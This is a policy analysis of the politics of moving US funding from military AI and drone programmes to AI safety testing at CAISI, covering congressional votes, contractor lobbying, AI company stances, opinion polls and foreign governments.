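*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. Most of these disagreements are about control and information, and they haven't made legislators want fewer drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee recommended nearly $92 billion more than the ordinary defence request for priorities that include drones. The U.S. House of Representatives' negotiated policy bill has sections on networked autonomous weapons that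 shoot down small drones and on how much autonomy uncrewed ships must have.

Legislators are willing to cut some defence spending, but they usually spend the savings on other defence programmes. *FY27 NDAA*, the House Armed Services Committee's summary of its bill, advertises both more than $30 billion in cuts to "wasteful spending" and faster progress on autonomous systems.

The last clear test of moving money from defence to civilian programmes came in July 2020. Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies proposed cutting the defence budget by 10 per cent, or about $74 billion, and spending the money on health care, housing and education in poor areas. Despite the pandemic, the House rejected the plan by 324 votes to 93, and the Senate by 77 to 23. Democrats controlled the House, but more of them voted against the plan than for it. A transfer of $80 million would be about a thousandth of the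 size, so it might attract much less opposition, but AI research has no comparable group of voters who would benefit directly.

### Contracts, investors and lobbying

Companies such as Anduril and Palantir, which sells data and targeting software, want larger and steadier orders. They would have reason to oppose a transfer of money from DAWG to CAISI, but little reason to oppose a bigger CAISI budget funded from elsewhere.

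Defence-technology companies and their investors have a lot at stake. In a 2024 paper for Brown University's Costs of War project, the anthropologist Roberto González estimated that investors put nearly $100 billion into defence-technology start-ups between 2021 and 2023. He also found that the five largest military contracts with major technology companies from 2018 to 2022 were worth up to $53 billion. Investors who have paid for a factory need the government to keep buying what it makes. Anduril expects to employ about 4,000 people at a new plant near Columbus, Ohio, which gives Ohio legislators in both parties a reason to protect the company's contracts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a small staff in the Washington area and California, so it can't offer legislators a comparable number of jobs.

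People also move between the companies and the government. In 2025 the Senate confirmed Michael Obadal, an Anduril executive, as the Army's second-highest civilian official. The same year the Army made senior technologists from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI part-time officers to advise it. These appointments may have brought in useful knowledge, but they also give weapons makers and AI companies access to officials that university laboratories don't have. Ayoub (2026) argues in *The Business of Military AI* that the Pentagon is buying new technology at "breakneck speed" and that weak oversight could endanger civil liberties and lives.

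The companies reply that they are challenging the old system of military contracting. Anduril develops many products with its investors' money and sells them when they are finished, whereas the government often pays a traditional contractor's costs as they arise. So if a drone fails, private investors bear more of the loss. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, also rejects the idea that less intelligent weapons are more moral, pointing out that a landmine can't distinguish a school bus from a tank.

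That is a fair answer to people who would replace smart weapons with crude ones, but not to those who want drones tested to see whether they can tell the difference. A company that pays for its own development still needs a customer, so it has as much reason as any other contractor to lobby for orders.

Legislators can act against defence contractors' wishes when they think the Pentagon is getting a bad deal. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to restrict contractors' share buybacks and dividends, and to make them share the information that troops need to repair equipment. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents many of the contractors, warned that these rules would discourage investment. But the legislators wanted better value from weapons spending, and nobody in that debate proposed reducing it.

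The largest known sums in AI politics are for influencing regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that wants light rules for AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which also owns part of Anduril. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards. A member of Congress who worries about these funds may think harder about a vote on AI regulation than about one on CAISI's budget.

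### AI companies and safety researchers

The main AI companies support government testing, at least when it is voluntary. In October 2024 more than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, asked Congress to make what is now CAISI permanent in law. The companies benefit because one respected government tester could spare them from dealing with many. These four also sell to the armed forces or want to, and none has campaigned to cut AI weapons. Anthropic comes closest to supporting a limit, but it objects to particular uses, and its objection partly depends on how reliable the models are.

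Surveys suggest that many AI researchers want safety to have a higher priority and oppose work on autonomous weapons. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Sixty-eight per cent said AI safety should have a higher priority, and 58 per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. Far fewer objected to work on military logistics. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the group AI Impacts, about 70 per cent wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research. Neither survey included a question about whether weapons budgets should fund that research, and researchers with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

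Safety organisations have practical reasons not to oppose weapons budgets. The defence bill is one of the few large laws that Congress passes every year, and groups such as Apollo Research use it to propose tests for deceptive models. To do this, they need help from committees that strongly support drones. If they also called for cuts to DAWG, they might lose that help and gain little from legislators who have no say over the bill. They would also divide their supporters, some of whom think the United States must stay ahead of China in military AI.

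### Arms-control and anti-militarist groups

Campaigners against autonomous weapons mostly want a treaty. Stop Killer Robots calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and for meaningful human control over other autonomous weapons. Such a treaty could make some projects illegal and so free up their budgets, but the campaign doesn't ask for that money to go to AI research.

Others want a smaller defence budget overall. Kosiak's *The President’s $1.5 Trillion Pentagon Budget Will Not Make the Country Safer*, published by the liberal Center for American Progress in June 2026, argues that the administration has not tied the money to a strategy and is inviting waste. Someone could accept that argument and still want to buy more cheap drones in place of expensive ships. Anti-militarist groups such as the National Priorities Project go further and compare military spending with the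 health care, schools or housing the same money could buy.

If these groups won a cut, AI safety would compete with all of those causes for the savings. Safety researchers and anti-militarists could still form an alliance, but it might break up over the money, as the alliance behind the Technology Reinvestment Project did in the 1990s.

### What polls have asked

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, half said they were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, and 10 per cent said they were more excited than concerned. The question didn't mention weapons or catastrophe, so the results don't separate people worried about losing a job from people worried about extinction.

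Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American leadership in AI, surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. When asked to choose, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent wanted faster development even if it meant weaker rules. This is good evidence that the public values safety above speed, although the wording combined AI safety with data security, which is popular in its own right.

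In the largest international poll on autonomous weapons, Ipsos surveyed nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries in November and December 2020 for Stop Killer Robots. It described weapons that would select and attack targets "without human intervention", unlike drones controlled by people, and asked how respondents felt about their use in war. Overall, 61 per cent were opposed and 21 per cent in favour. In the United States, 55 per cent were opposed. The poll took place before the full-scale war in Ukraine, and its question did not cover weapons whose attacks a person approves, which make up most of the AI weapons discussed in this report.

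Support for autonomous weapons also depends on the circumstances. In survey experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans were significantly more willing to have the United States develop these weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Respondents were also much more willing to use the weapons if that would protect American troops. Supporters of DAWG routinely make both points, so a public campaign over its budget would probably produce less opposition to the weapons than the Ipsos figures suggest.

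No published poll appears to have asked whether money should move from AI weapons to AI safety research. The closest polls are about defence spending as a whole, and their results conflict. In July 2020 Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, found that 56 per cent of likely voters supported a 10 per cent defence cut to pay for things such as fighting the coronavirus, education and housing. After the 2024 election, 79 per cent of Americans told the Ronald Reagan Institute, which favours a strong military, that they supported higher military spending. The polls differ in year and sample, and also in wording, because Data for Progress named popular things the money could buy, while the Reagan Institute didn't mention what people would have to give up.

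A useful poll would ask about a specific sum. It could tell one group that Congress might move $80 million of DAWG's proposed $1 billion to testing AI models for dangerous abilities, and tell another that the $80 million would be new money. The difference between the two groups would show how much support is lost by taking the money from weapons. A third group could also be told that China is building similar weapons.

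### Other governments and the UN

Britain has increased spending on both AI safety and autonomous weapons. The one large transfer its ministers have made was from overseas aid to defence. Neither Labour nor the Conservatives have proposed paying for AI safety by buying fewer drones.

The EU regulates civilian AI more strictly than the United States, but its AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In 2018 the European Parliament voted 566 to 47 for a resolution calling for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. But member states control their own armies, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has changed their priorities. In March 2025 the European Commission proposed a plan to raise up to €800 billion for defence and listed AI among the areas needing investment.

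China's leaders have spoken in favour of both AI safety work and limits on AI weapons. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brings risks never seen before, and called for systems to monitor them and respond. At UN talks in 2018 Chinese diplomats supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But China's definition covers only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that can learn to exceed what people expect of them, so the ban would leave almost all of the weapons in this report legal. China has published no plan to pay for safety research out of its military budget.

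The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has asked governments to move money out of their armed forces. His September 2025 report, *The Security We Need*, put world military spending at $2.7 trillion in 2024 and estimated that $93 billion a year, less than 4 per cent of that total, would be enough to end hunger by 2030. Guterres argued that excessive military spending can make countries less secure by taking money from the things that prevent conflict. He recommended more diplomacy, more open military budgets and more money for development.

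UN members requested Guterres's report in 2024, but they don't have to follow it. Three months before it came out, NATO countries agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5 per cent of GDP by 2035. The report offers little direct support for AI safety research, because its proposals are about poverty, health, education and climate change. A government persuaded by Guterres might well move money from drones to vaccines instead of to AI safety research.

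### What could pass now

The four proposals in this debate have very different chances in Washington. The ranking below is a judgement based on the votes and actions described above. The first three would each provide tens of millions of dollars a year for safety or security work. A "cut" here means less money for AI weapons than the year before, not less than the Pentagon requested, since Congress already gives DAWG far less than the Pentagon requests.

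| Rank | Proposal | Best sign of support | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New money for safety research | Unanimous committee vote on CAISI | The House plans to cut CAISI's parent agency |
| 2 | A reserved share of defence money | Senate committee support for testing rules | The Pentagon has shrunk its own test office |
| 3 | A transfer from AI weapons to a civilian agency | Bipartisan support for the agency that would receive it | No visible sponsor, and two sets of committees must agree |
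| 4 | A cut in AI weapons | Anti-militarist groups and some Democrats | Both parties' leaders want more drones |

New money comes first because it doesn't require anyone to give up a weapon. Its supporters have until 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends and any bill that hasn't passed, including the one on CAISI, has to start again. The unanimous committee vote would make the CAISI bill easier to reintroduce, but it wouldn't bind the new members or the committees that provide the money.

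A reserved share could become a stronger option than new money if supporters wanted hundreds of millions of dollars instead of tens. That sum would be a large increase for the bill that funds CAISI but a small item in the defence bill. A reserved share would also suit legislators who want to be seen as strong on defence. But supporters would have to accept that Hegseth or his successor would influence how the money was spent.

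A small transfer is possible in principle, because $80 million is only about a tenth of the increase the House bill would give DAWG. But someone on the defence side would have to give up money to another committee, and the companies that lost orders would complain. The transfer would need a sponsor with influence on both sides, as Nunn and Lugar had in 1991. Obernolte is the most obvious champion for CAISI, but he sought a higher budget for it without suggesting that the money come from DAWG.

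A cut has the least support. Even the Democrats who wrote the rules on autonomous weapons haven't made lower spending a condition of their votes. A serious accident with an American drone could change that, but Congress might respond by paying for more testing instead, which would help the second proposal more than the fourth.
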